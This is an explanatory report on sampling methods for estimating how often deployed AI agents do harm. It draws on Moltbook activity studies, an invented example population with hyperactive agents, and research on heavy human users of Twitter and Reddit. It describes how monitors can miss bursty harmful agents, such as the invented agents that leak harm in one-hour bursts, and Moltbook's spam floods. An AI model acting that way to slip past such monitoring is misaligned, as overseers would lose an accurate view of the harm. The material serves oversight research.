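# Sampling Designs for Monitoring AI Agents When a Few Are Hyperactive

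## Basic ideas about agents, operators and sampling

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as sending emails, editing files or posting messages, with little human direction at each step. People who monitor agents in everyday use want to know how often those agents do harm, usually expressed as a rate, such as four harmful actions in every hundred. A written rule defines which actions count as harmful, for instance publishing someone else's password. To get an exact rate, the monitor would have to judge every action against the rule. If a group of agents takes a million actions in a month and a person needs two minutes to judge each one, the job would take more than sixteen years of full-time work. A language model can judge actions much faster, but somebody then has to compare a sample of its judgments with careful human ones. In practice, a monitor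 can get trustworthy labels (harmful or harmless) for perhaps a few thousand actions out of millions.

Statisticians have long used small samples to draw conclusions about a whole, such as an electorate or a company's accounts. Sampling AI agents is harder because a handful of them can produce half of the log, sometimes within hours. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, until the platform intervened and their share of activity fell to 0.5%. An estimated rate of harm on such a platform depends heavily on whether the sample includes accounts like these and on which week it came from.

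### Agents, operators and actions

For counting purposes, an agent is one account. An operator is a person or organisation that runs one or more agents. An operator who runs the same AI software on two laptops, each with its own account on a website, runs two agents. An action is one recorded thing that an agent does, such as a post, a comment or a tool call (a request to another program, for example to delete a file).

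Monitors count accounts because logs seldom identify the people behind them, but the number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of people. When Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million registered agents, researchers at the security company Wiz got into its unprotected database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Even that average is misleading, because one person may account for much of the total. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, had directed his own agent to register a million users.

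Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Form Without Function* that almost every operator handle controls a single agent. They looked at 106,916 handles on X, formerly Twitter, that Moltbook profiles link to as their agents' owners. Because 99.99% of the handles control exactly one agent, they concluded that the site has no bot farms. *MoltGraph* (2026), a separate dataset, has a similar pattern, except that the handle of Moltbook's creator has 2,328 agents. The next largest has 4. These counts and Wiz's can both be right, because Wiz counted every registration while Zerhoudi and colleagues worked from profiles with a linked handle. But one person can open many X accounts, so a handle is a poor stand-in for an operator, and the data don't support their conclusion about bot farms.

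Posts under an agent's name also may not have been written by an AI. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent with a simple web request. Li, judging by irregular gaps between posts, classed 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to assess as human-influenced. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting agents, at speeds no human typist could reach. Whether a human or an AI wrote a post may not matter much to a monitor measuring how often passwords leak, since the leak does the same damage either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the resulting rate as a fact about AI models.

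### Moltbook and the heartbeat

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a version of the discussion site Reddit for AI agents, which post, comment and vote in topic forums while people can only watch. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that users install on their own computers and that lets a language model use their files and messaging apps. To join, the user has the agent install Moltbook's "skill", a text file of instructions. The agent then registers with one request to the site's API, its interface for other programs, and the user confirms ownership by email and a post on X. Anyone can read the posts through the same API, which makes Moltbook's agents the best-documented large population of agents. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) used the API to collect 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from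 the site's creation to 6 October 2026, and released the data. Companies that run agents for paying customers seldom publish anything comparable. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site, as Fortune reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

Most software agents sit idle until something wakes them. In OpenClaw, this is often the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to run its list of tasks. For example, an agent with a half-hour heartbeat wakes at 9:00, checks its owner's inbox, finds nothing urgent and stops until 9:30. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each heartbeat sends the model a standard prompt to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software normally discards. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an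 hour with some kinds of login. Operators can change the interval, limit the heartbeat to certain hours of the day or switch it off. They can also wake an agent by hand.

Moltbook adds an item to that checklist. In the original version, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted shortly after launch, agents were to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow it if four or more hours had passed since their last check. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the interval dropped to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that obeyed the first version could visit at most six times a day, while the second allows 48 visits. A harm rate measured in the site's first week therefore comes from agents on a different schedule from those measured in its third. Because all these agents fetch the same file, an edit to it can also change what thousands of them do at about the same time.

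A visit is different from an action, because an agent may read the feed and post nothing, or post several comments before it goes idle again. An operator who wants a high volume of posts can skip the heartbeat and have a script send them directly to the API as fast as the site accepts them.

Any figure for harm on Moltbook based on the public record covers only posts and comments, however large the sample. The record leaves out the private messages between agents, which Nagli could read only because of the security hole, and the tool calls that agents make on their owners' computers. It also leaves out the files in which owners describe their agents' character and duties, which stay on private machines, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out.

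### Samples, estimates and errors

The sampling frame is the list or stream from which a sample is drawn, such as the site's feed of newest posts. An action missing from the frame cannot be selected, no matter how many actions the monitor labels. De Marzo and colleagues report gaps in their frame. Their crawler caught essentially every new post in the launch weeks but only about 85% from June onward. The API also returns at most 100 comments per request, so they can guarantee a complete set of comments only for posts with fewer than 100. Posts with 100 or more comments make up 0.49% of posts but hold roughly 62% of all comments, so the frame's completeness is least certain where agents are busiest.

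Researchers also remove material from a frame on purpose. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These were only 0.8% of all posts, but they contained about half of all stored comments. Excluding them is sensible in a study of how discussions grow. A monitor who did the same when measuring harm would lose about half the comments before sampling, and the lost comments would quite possibly be more harmful than the rest.

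In a simple random sample, every possible set of a given size has the same chance of selection. To draw one, a monitor could number a million actions and have a computer pick 2,000 different numbers at random. Agents then appear roughly in proportion to their activity, so an agent that took 5% of the actions supplies about 5% of the sample. The first 2,000 posts a site displays are not a simple random sample, because the site's ranking determines which posts appear first.

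An estimate is a figure that the monitor computes from the sample to approximate the unknown true value. If 80 of the 2,000 sampled actions are harmful, the estimated share of harmful actions is 4%.

Estimates can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average of the estimates that a method would give over many repetitions. A monitor who samples only during office hours, when most of the harm happens at night, will report too low a rate on average. Collecting ten times as many office-hour labels will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias. Variance is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Five monitors who each draw 2,000 actions from the same list might find 70, 84, 92, 76 and 78 harmful ones, giving estimates from 3.5% to 4.6%, even though none of them made a mistake. The mean squared error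 of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias.

For a simple random sample that is small next to the whole, the variance of an estimated rate is close to

p(1 − p) / n

where p is the true rate and n is the number of labelled actions. The monitor doesn't know p and puts the estimate in its place. With p at 0.04 and n at 2,000 the formula gives 0.0000192. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

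A confidence interval turns that number into a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the monitor with 80 harmful actions, it runs from 3.1% to 4.9%. The 95% means that if many monitors drew samples and computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels, or 8,000 in this case.

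Such an interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so the office-hours monitor can publish a narrow interval that misses the true value. The formula also assumes that the monitor drew actions one by one from the entire list. Labeling 100 actions from each of 20 agents also gives 2,000 labels, but actions by the same agent tend to resemble one another, so estimates can vary much more from sample to sample than the formula indicates.

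### The example population

In an invented population, unlike on any real platform, the true values are known, so a sampling method can be checked against them. This report uses an invented population, called the example population, in which 11,010 agents take exactly one million actions in total over 30 days.

Ten of the agents are hyperactive, meaning that they take hundreds or thousands of times as many actions as the typical agent. Each takes 50,000 actions, while the typical agent here takes 10. Two of the ten do harm in 30% of their actions, and each of these two acts in a single one-hour burst. The other eight do no harm. The remaining agents are 1,000 regular agents, which take 400 actions each, 1% of them harmful, and 10,000 light agents, which take 10 actions each, 0.5% of them harmful.

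| Group | Agents | Actions per agent | Total actions | Share harmful | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperactive, harmful | 2 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| Hyperactive, harmless | 8 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Regular | 1,000 | 400 | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 |
| Light | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| All | 11,010 | – | 1,000,000 | 3.45% | 34,500 |

The harmful actions total 30,000 + 4,000 + 500 = 34,500, or 3.45% of all actions. The two harmful hyperactive agents take 30,000 of these, or 87%. Averaging over agents, or over the people who see the harm, would give a different figure from the 3.45%.

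The rates of harm are invented round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The uneven spread of activity across agents exaggerates a real pattern. On Moltbook, the busiest 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of posts over 60 days, while the median agent wrote three, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). In the example population, fewer than 0.1% of agents take half of all actions, which is closer to the case of Li's four commenting accounts. Fifty thousand actions in an hour is about 14 a second, and real agents can act this fast. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one with 58,995 actions and a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them.

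A simple random sample from the complete 30-day log would estimate the 3.45% without bias, even though the log includes hyperactive agents. But monitors often work from a shorter record, and a one-day record may contain neither of the two bursts.

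## How unequal and bursty agent activity is

A few agents take a large share of the actions, and they take them in very little time, so a short record can miss a burst. A monitor can measure both the inequality and the burstiness from a log of account names and timestamps, before anyone has judged whether the actions are harmful.

### Measures of concentration

The top share is the share of all actions that the busiest agents take, usually the busiest 1%. In the example population, the busiest 1% are 110 agents, ten hyperactive and 100 regular, and they take 54% of the actions.

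The Gini coefficient covers the whole population in one number, from 0 when all agents act equally often to almost 1 when one agent does everything. It is the average difference in actions between two agents, divided by twice the mean number of actions per agent:

G = (average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (2 × average of xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the number of actions by agent i. Two random agents in the example population differ by 155 actions on average, and the mean is 91, so the Gini is 0.85. Without the ten hyperactive agents it would be 0.71. That is a modest drop, given that those ten take half of all actions, so a monitor worried about hyperactive agents learns more from the top share.

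Researchers usually compute the Gini coefficient, G, over agents that acted at least once. If a fraction a of registered accounts has acted, the Gini over all registered accounts is 1 − a(1 − G). With 12% of accounts active, including the inactive ones raises the Gini from 0.75 to 0.97.

A power law describes how quickly agents become rarer as activity rises. Under a power law, the share of agents with y actions is proportional to

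y^(−α)

and a smaller exponent α means more very busy agents. The share of agents with at least y actions falls more slowly, as y^(−(α − 1)). With α at 1.70, one-fifth as many agents reach 1,000 actions as reach 100, and one-fifth of those reach 10,000.

When the exponent α is below 2, the distribution has no finite mean. At α = 1.70, each tenfold step up in activity has about a fifth as many agents but ten times the actions per agent, so it adds about twice as many actions as the step below it, and the total never levels off. A real platform has a finite number of agents and therefore a finite average, but that average depends on how many agents a researcher observes. At this exponent, observing ten times as many agents typically raises the busiest agent's count about 27-fold and the average about 2.7-fold.

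Sampling from the example population causes a similar problem, even though the population doesn't follow a power law. A random sample of 500 agents has a 63% chance of containing none of the ten hyperactive ones, in which case its average is about 45 actions instead of the true 91. If the sample includes one of them, the average is about 145, so very few samples of this size give an average near 91.

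### Measures of burstiness

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's actions is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 0 for an agent that acts exactly every half hour, and above 1 for one that repeatedly takes many actions in quick succession and then stops for a while.

A value of 1 corresponds to a Poisson process, in which actions arrive at random at a constant average rate. Such a process is memoryless, meaning that the chance of an action in the next minute is the same whether the last one came a second ago or a day ago. The gaps between actions follow an exponential distribution. If they average ten minutes, 9.5% of them are shorter than a minute and 0.25% are longer than an hour. Bursty activity with the same average gap has more very short gaps and more very long ones.

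The coefficient depends only on the gaps between actions, so it ignores the idle weeks before and after a single burst. If each of the two harmful hyperactive agents in the example population spaces its 50,000 actions evenly over its single hour, its coefficient is close to 0, just as for an agent on a timer. To find such agents, a monitor should also compute the share of each agent's actions that fall in its busiest hour, which is 100% for these two.

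### Concentration on Moltbook

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the site's first 3.5 days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The Gini coefficient for posts and comments combined was 0.839, higher than that for income in almost any country, and the power-law exponent was 1.70.

Comments are distributed much more unequally than posts. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,083 accounts over 12 days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts, 0.926 for comments and 0.861 for both together. Almost a third of the accounts only commented, including one with 2,480 comments, so a monitor who samples only posts will miss them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counted 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors up to 8 February, or about 7 each, and 1.84 million comments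 by 18,285 commenters, or about 100 each.

Scripts for making money don't seem to explain the inequality in posts. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 62.8% of posts over two months were short commands for actions such as claiming or launching cryptocurrency tokens, mostly by agents that posted nothing else. Among the remaining posts, which are in ordinary language, the busiest 1% of agents wrote 31.7%, the same share as for all posts.

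The exponent for those ordinary-language posts is 1.72, close to Holtz's 1.70. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* takes the similarity as a sign that the inequality was in place within a week and stayed stable. But Holtz counted posts and comments together, which weakens the comparison. The fit also starts at two posts, so it mostly reflects agents that posted a handful of times and provides little information about the busiest.

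Price and colleagues examined the most active agents separately. Their curve for the share of agents with at least y actions has a slope of −0.80 up to about 580 actions and −1.21 beyond. These slopes imply exponents of 1.80 and 2.21, and the second would give a finite mean. However, they could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, which lowers the counts of the most prolific commenters most and may have produced the change in slope. Their sample of 20,040 posts is also less than a tenth of the number that Li, Li and Zhou counted up to the same date. Whether activity on Moltbook has a finite mean is therefore unsettled.

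In practice, the average has kept rising as researchers collected more. Dividing the posts and comments in four datasets by the number of active agents gives these means:

| Dataset | Period | Active agents | Posts and comments | Mean per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 6,159 | 0.13 million | 21 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 120,852 | 8.0 million | 66 |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 61 days | 175,036 | 13.4 million | 77 |
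| De Marzo and colleagues | 8 months | 184,909 | 23.8 million | 129 |

Longer observation accounts for some of the rise, since agents that stay have more time to act. The last figure falls to about 75 without the spam-flooded posts that De Marzo and colleagues excluded. The typical agent is far below all of these averages, with a median of 4 contributions in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Estimates of the busiest agent's activity vary even more. The top account has 2,633 actions in *MoltGraph*, 46,074 comments in Li's data, and 964,438 contributions in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues. The three busiest accounts in that last dataset made 27% of everything collected. The datasets cover different weeks and different parts of the site, and collection tools miss the most activity when agents are busiest. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) fetched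 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. That was enough for an ordinary day, but on 9 February agents wrote about 371,000 posts, and the researchers estimate that they collected fewer than 10% of them.

A monitor can also make the opposite error by filing all comments with no author name under one label, such as "unknown", which makes them look like the work of one hyperactive agent. Li found 174,282 such comments. Price and colleagues left unnamed authors out of their counts per agent.

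### Bursts on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the busiest agents follow a Poisson process. An agent that watches the feed and decides about each new post independently should roughly follow one. They took the 100 agents with the most actions among those still active in the last two days of the 40-day record, and pooled the 545,833 gaps between these agents' actions. They found that 26.1% of the gaps were shorter than one second. The best-fitting exponential curve was off by as much as 42 percentage points in the share of gaps below a given length, and they rejected the Poisson process.

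Pooling weakens this test because the combined gaps of 100 agents that each followed a Poisson process, but at different speeds, would not fit a single exponential curve either. The finding that 99 of the 100 agents are irregular doesn't settle the matter, because Zerhoudi and colleagues count an agent as irregular if its coefficient of variation is above 0.7. A Poisson process has a coefficient of 1, so it would also count as irregular.

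The speeds of single agents are better evidence of bursts. The busiest agent took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. A memoryless agent with the same median gap would have finished that many actions in about 17 minutes. Unless the real agent was active for only about that long, it worked in bursts separated by long pauses.

The 100 agents also exclude the most extreme cases. The three accounts with the most contributions (964,438, 947,272 and 279,631) all far exceed 58,995, so they must have stopped contributing before the last two days. A study of persistent agents leaves out accounts that flood the site and then stop, which may be the ones a safety monitor most needs to see.

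### Agents that go silent

Most agents on Moltbook don't stay active. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions did nothing in the final two days of their data. Two days is a short window, and an agent that posts once a week would often be inactive throughout it. But De Marzo and colleagues, with eight months of data, found that the number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold.

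Many agents are active only briefly. Price and colleagues measured the time between each account's first and last action and found a median of 2.48 minutes. About 46% of accounts acted only once, and 24% were still acting a day after their first action. These figures understate how long agents stay active, because an account that joined on the eleventh day of the 12-day study could be observed for two days at most.

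The active agents in De Marzo and colleagues' data make up only about 12% of the 1.5 million registered. A monitor who draws 1,000 names from the register can expect about 120 that ever posted or commented, and far fewer that did so in any given week. A list of the agents active during the study period is a much better sampling frame.

### Two readings of irregular timing

Li and Zerhoudi et al. both found that most of the agents they examined act at irregular times. Li takes irregular timing as a sign that a person is prompting the agent, while Zerhoudi et al. take it as a sign that software is working through actions in batches.

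Li argues that if an agent wakes on a heartbeat of four hours or more and posts each time, the gaps between its posts should be nearly equal. A person who tells it to post at odd moments makes the gaps less even. Li computed the coefficient of variation of these gaps for 9,838 authors and classified those below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%), and the rest as mixed.

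A timer sets when an agent wakes, but the coefficient measures when it posts. The invented agents below show how easily these times can differ. The first four run without any prompting.

| Invented agent | Coefficient of variation | Class under Li's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at a random one in ten of its heartbeats | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Writes three posts, one minute apart, at every four-hour heartbeat | 1.40 | Human-influenced |
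| Posts at every heartbeat, with 20 gaps of four hours and then 100 of half an hour | 1.20 | Human-influenced |
| Posts only when its owner tells it to, every morning at nine | 0 | Autonomous |

The fourth agent is realistic, because Moltbook switched to the shorter interval in the middle of Li's two-week study. Li's figures also fit poorly with a four-hour interval. The median autonomous author wrote 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can write only six.

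Li's main evidence comes from an outage that kept Moltbook offline until 3 February after a security breach. Agents needed new credentials to return. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction came back first. But every agent needed its owner to renew the credentials, so an early return may only show that the owner was paying attention. Li also gives a conflicting account of the same days, in which agents on a heartbeat needed no manual work and resumed before people did. Li acknowledges that there were no posts of known origin to test the method on.

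The speeds give stronger support to Zerhoudi and colleagues' claim that software carried out the bursts, but a person may have started the script and chosen its targets. Because speed doesn't show who decided on the actions, both readings can be true of the same agent. The readings also rest on different agents and actions. Li used posts from nearly 10,000 authors, while Zerhoudi and colleagues used posts and comments from 100.

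Irregular timing also has more mundane causes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook with a 20-minute timer. When sessions hit limits on computing resources or on requests to the site, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They did this to keep the schedule going, not to tell the agents what to write.

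Combining several signs is more careful. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent as probably human-controlled only if it meets at least three of four criteria: few posts overnight, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven hourly counts, and posts almost entirely at weekends. This rule picks out 942 agents, but an automatic agent on a laptop that its owner closes every evening could also meet the first three criteria. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) takes the strictest position, that no method can establish whether a single Moltbook post was autonomous or directed by a person.

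Excluding agents because of their timing can hide harm from a monitor. Suppose a monitor of the example population decides that the two harmful hyperactive agents are scripts rather than real AI agents and drops them. The measured share of harmful actions falls from 3.45% to 0.5%, although the 30,000 harmful actions still happened. Timing also can't classify most agents. Li had to leave out 82% of authors because they had fewer than five posts, so any classification needs a large "unknown" group.

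Timing is still useful for finding fast or bursty agents and making sure a sample includes them. If the monitor needs to know who or what initiated an action, it is better to record that directly. A company that hosts agents can log whether a timer, a person's message or another program activated the agent each time.

### Other kinds of agents

Agents outside Moltbook also act in bursts, at least over seconds. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser. These agents pause while the model computes its next actions, then carry out several clicks or keystrokes in quick succession. Some burstiness therefore comes from how such agents work and can occur without spam or human intervention.

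The pattern varies between products. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded the web requests of six agents and found that Claude was fast and consistent across repeated trials, while Gemini was slow but evenly paced. The paper attributes such differences mainly to the design of the surrounding system and warns that timing may change with the task or the website, so a threshold that separates fast from slow agents on Moltbook may be useless elsewhere.

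Experiments like these can't show how unequal activity is across a deployed population, because the researchers decide how much work each agent gets. Moltbook is also an imperfect guide, because posting there costs little and some operators could earn tokens by posting in volume. Someone who runs a coding agent on GitHub usually pays for the computing and wants finished software, so they have less reason to generate needless activity. But one large company might run coding agents day and night while thousands of hobbyists use theirs once a week, and activity could be just as unequal.

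Moltbook shows how extremely unequal agent activity can be, but its figures don't justify assuming that the most active coding agents or commercial assistants account for the same share of activity. A monitor with access to their logs can measure that share by counting tool calls per account, which takes a few minutes and requires no labels.

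## What studies of the busiest human users found

The Moltbook counts measure how unevenly activity is spread among agents, but not how much of the harm comes from the busiest ones. Researchers have measured the busiest users' share of harm for people on Twitter and Reddit. Nearly all of their data date from before 2022, so the figures may not describe either site today.

### Tweets and false news

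Pew Research Center (2019) surveyed 2,791 American adults who used Twitter and agreed to share their account names. They came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by random sampling, so the survey included people who rarely tweeted, most of whom a sample of tweets would have missed. The busiest 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. Pew Research Center (2021) found that the busiest 25% wrote 97% of the tweets from June to September 2021. The cut-offs differ, so the two results don't show whether activity became more concentrated. Of the tweets from the busiest 25%, only 14% were original posts, while 49% were retweets, which pass on someone else's tweet, and 33% were replies.

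*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) examined a panel of 16,442 active accounts matched to voter records. It classified fake news by publisher, counting every political link to a site without proper editorial checks. Just 0.1% of the panel, or about 16 people, made 79.8% of the fake news shares. The median member of this group tweeted 71 times a day, 710 times the panel median of 0.1.

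Sixteen people are too few to support many conclusions. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. The 2,107 people who shared the most fake news, 0.3% of the sample, accounted for 80% of the fake news shared. For other political news, 11,199 people accounted for 80%.

These "supersharers" shared an average of 15.9 political links a day, about 50 times the panel's average. Of those links, 2.8 (18%) led to fake news sites, whereas fake news made up 7.0% of all the political news that the panel shared on an average day.

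Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of their heaviest sharers used software to post. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for this and found little evidence of it. At most 7.1% of supersharers were bots, supersharers posted at the same times of day as other people, and three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets. Persistent retweeting by hand would explain the volume. However, *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) states that the researchers built the panel by matching the names and locations on Twitter accounts to voter records. An automated account with an invented name was unlikely to be included, so the low share of bots may not hold for Twitter as a whole.

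A few heavy readers can also distort a rate. Grinberg and colleagues estimated what appeared in each person's feed. Across the whole panel, 5.0% of political links in feeds led to fake news. In the average person's feed the share was 1.18%, after the researchers excluded the most extreme 1% of accounts. Including those accounts could raise the average by at most about one percentage point, even if their feeds contained only fake news. They affect the panel-wide share much more. The 1% of people with the most political links in their feeds received 74% of the fake news, and without them the 5.0% would fall to about 1.5%.

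### Toxic comments on Reddit

In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.8 billion English comments that 32.1 million accounts wrote between January 2020 and June 2021. A Google classifier gave each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The researchers flagged every account with at least one comment above 0.9, then counted all comments above 0.8 from those accounts as toxic. They checked a sample of these comments by hand and found that 72% were toxic.

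One study flagged 929,000 accounts, or 3.1% of all accounts. These accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments, but about one in 40 of their comments was toxic. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of all comments.

People who comment more are more likely to be flagged for toxicity at least once, even if their comments are no more toxic than anyone else's. If 1% of everyone's comments were toxic, a person with 10 comments would have a 10% chance of at least one toxic comment, and a person with 400 would have a 98% chance. Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much people posted and toxic behaviour.

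The accounts with the highest rates of toxicity were the least active. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the flagged accounts into three groups. "Serial abusers" wrote a median of 25 comments, 18% of them toxic, and produced 3.1% of the toxic comments, so banning them would have removed very little of the harm. "Occasional abusers" wrote a median of 521 comments, 2.4% of them toxic, and produced about 70% of the toxic comments.

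The counting rule limits what the study can show about how concentrated toxicity is. All the toxic comments come from 3.1% of accounts by definition, because the researchers ignored comments scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 from everyone else. They did this because only 29% of such comments turned out to be toxic when they checked, but 29% of a large number could still be many toxic comments.

### Why people overestimate the number of harmful users

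Americans think harmful social media users are much more common than they are. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 adults in three studies. Participants read how Kumar and colleagues had defined toxicity and then guessed what share of Reddit accounts had posted a toxic comment. Their average guess was about 41%, which is about 13 times the true share of 3.1%. Participants in one of the studies also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the measured share was 8.5%.

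Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice how much harmful content there is and mistake it for a large number of harmful users. Readers come across someone who posts a hundred times far more often than someone who posts once. Suppose that 99 members of a forum each write one polite comment and the hundredth writes 99 abusive ones. Half of the comments are abusive, so a reader who assumes that each comment comes from a different person will conclude that half of the members are abusive, when only 1% are.

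This explanation is plausible, but the surveys don't test it directly. Participants guessed the toxic accounts' share of all content almost correctly, at 38% against the true 33%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that people perceive the volume of toxicity about right. But the 33% covers everything those accounts wrote, most of it harmless, and a reader of a harmless comment can't tell that its author was abusive somewhere else. Participants did underestimate how active toxic accounts are. On average, they thought such accounts' share of content was 2.6 times their share of users, when it was 11 times.

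Other explanations are possible. People tend to overestimate the size of small groups in general, and they remember hostile posts better than friendly ones. The surveys didn't record what participants had seen on Reddit, and people who spent more time there guessed no better or worse.

Confusion about the definition of "toxic" isn't the main cause of the overestimate. In the second study, 185 participants sorted 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic with high accuracy, and still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic ones. But the size of the error depends on the definition. If a score of 0.5 counts as toxic, the true share of accounts rises to 33.1%, and the overestimate shrinks to about eight percentage points.

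### The dispute over spam accounts on Twitter

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that logged in on a given day through a site or app that could show ads. Musk disputed the figure and tried to cancel the purchase in July. Twitter sued. *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reproduces both sides' arguments.

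Twitter based its spam estimate on human reviews of 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. Musk's lawyers objected that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users. The objection is mistaken, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction of the population it covers. With 9,000 accounts and a spam rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 5.5%. With one day's 100 accounts, it would run from roughly 1% to 9%, but Twitter published only quarterly averages.

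Poor selection or lenient reviewers could still have biased the estimate. The judge addressed this problem in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* (McCormick, 2022). She called Musk's data demands "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts from the last quarter of 2021 and show how it had selected them.

Sampling from each day's users also gives short-lived accounts little weight. An account that logs in every day has 90 chances of selection in a quarter, while a spam account that Twitter suspends after one day has one. Musk's lawyers complained that Twitter had counted over 14 million accounts in the first quarter of 2022 that it suspended before the quarter ended. Twitter answered that these accounts added less than a million to the average daily count. Both statements can be true if the suspended accounts were active for an average of about six days or less.

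Musk's side ran the accounts visible in Twitter's stream of public activity through Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account looks, and concluded that a third of them might be false or spam. About 70% of daily users don't appear in the stream because they neither tweet nor like anything publicly. Even if all of those were real people, a third of the remaining 30% would be 10% of daily users. Twitter replied that the stream also includes accounts outside its daily count, and that Botometer, which had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot, doesn't use Twitter's definition of spam.

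*Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) shows how much the choice of accounts matters. Varol used a similar tool on accounts from a public sample of tweets from summer 2021 and got three different answers depending on how he treated accounts that had since disappeared.

Bots can make up a much larger share of tweets than of accounts. In *Estimating Twitter's Bot-Free Monetizable Daily Active Users (mDAU)*, Abelev, Azia and colleagues at the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that only 19% of real American users post on a given day. If there are five bots for every 100 real users, and all the bots post, then 5 of every 24 posting accounts are bots. Bots would write 20.8% of the content if all these accounts posted equally often, or 29.2% if each bot posted 1.57 times as much as a person, a ratio from earlier research. These shares are calculated from assumptions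 rather than counted from tweets, and they would be too high if many spam accounts only followed others and never posted.

| Source | Estimated share of spam or bots | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Under 5% | Accounts logged in on a given day |
| Musk's lawyers | At least 10% | Accounts logged in on a given day |
| Musk's lawyers | 33% | Accounts with visible activity |
| Varol | 8.6% | Accounts in the tweet sample that still existed a year later |
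| Varol | 16.6% | All accounts in the tweet sample, judged by their profiles at the time |
| Varol | 19.9% | All accounts in the tweet sample, counting every deleted one as a bot |
| Abelev and colleagues | 20.8% to 29.2% | Tweets and replies, if bots equal 5% of real daily users |

Musk's own consultants also disagreed with each other. *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter* (Duffy and Fung, 2022) reports that one firm put bots at 5.3% of users and another at 11%. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 without a trial, so no court ruled on the figures.

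Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, whose group created Botometer, argued in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that it matters little to individual users whether Twitter's bot share is 5% or 20%, because what they see depends on whom they follow and which topics interest them. Elon Musk saw far more spam than most people because he had more than 110 million followers and attracted cryptocurrency scams.

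### Limits on people that agents lack

People have to sleep, and Abelev and colleagues found that 99% of the people in their panels went at least 4.5 hours a day without online activity. An agent can work all night and much faster than a person. At 71 tweets a day, the median supersharer of 2016 would need 37 years to match the 964,438 contributions that Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded from one Moltbook account within 40 days.

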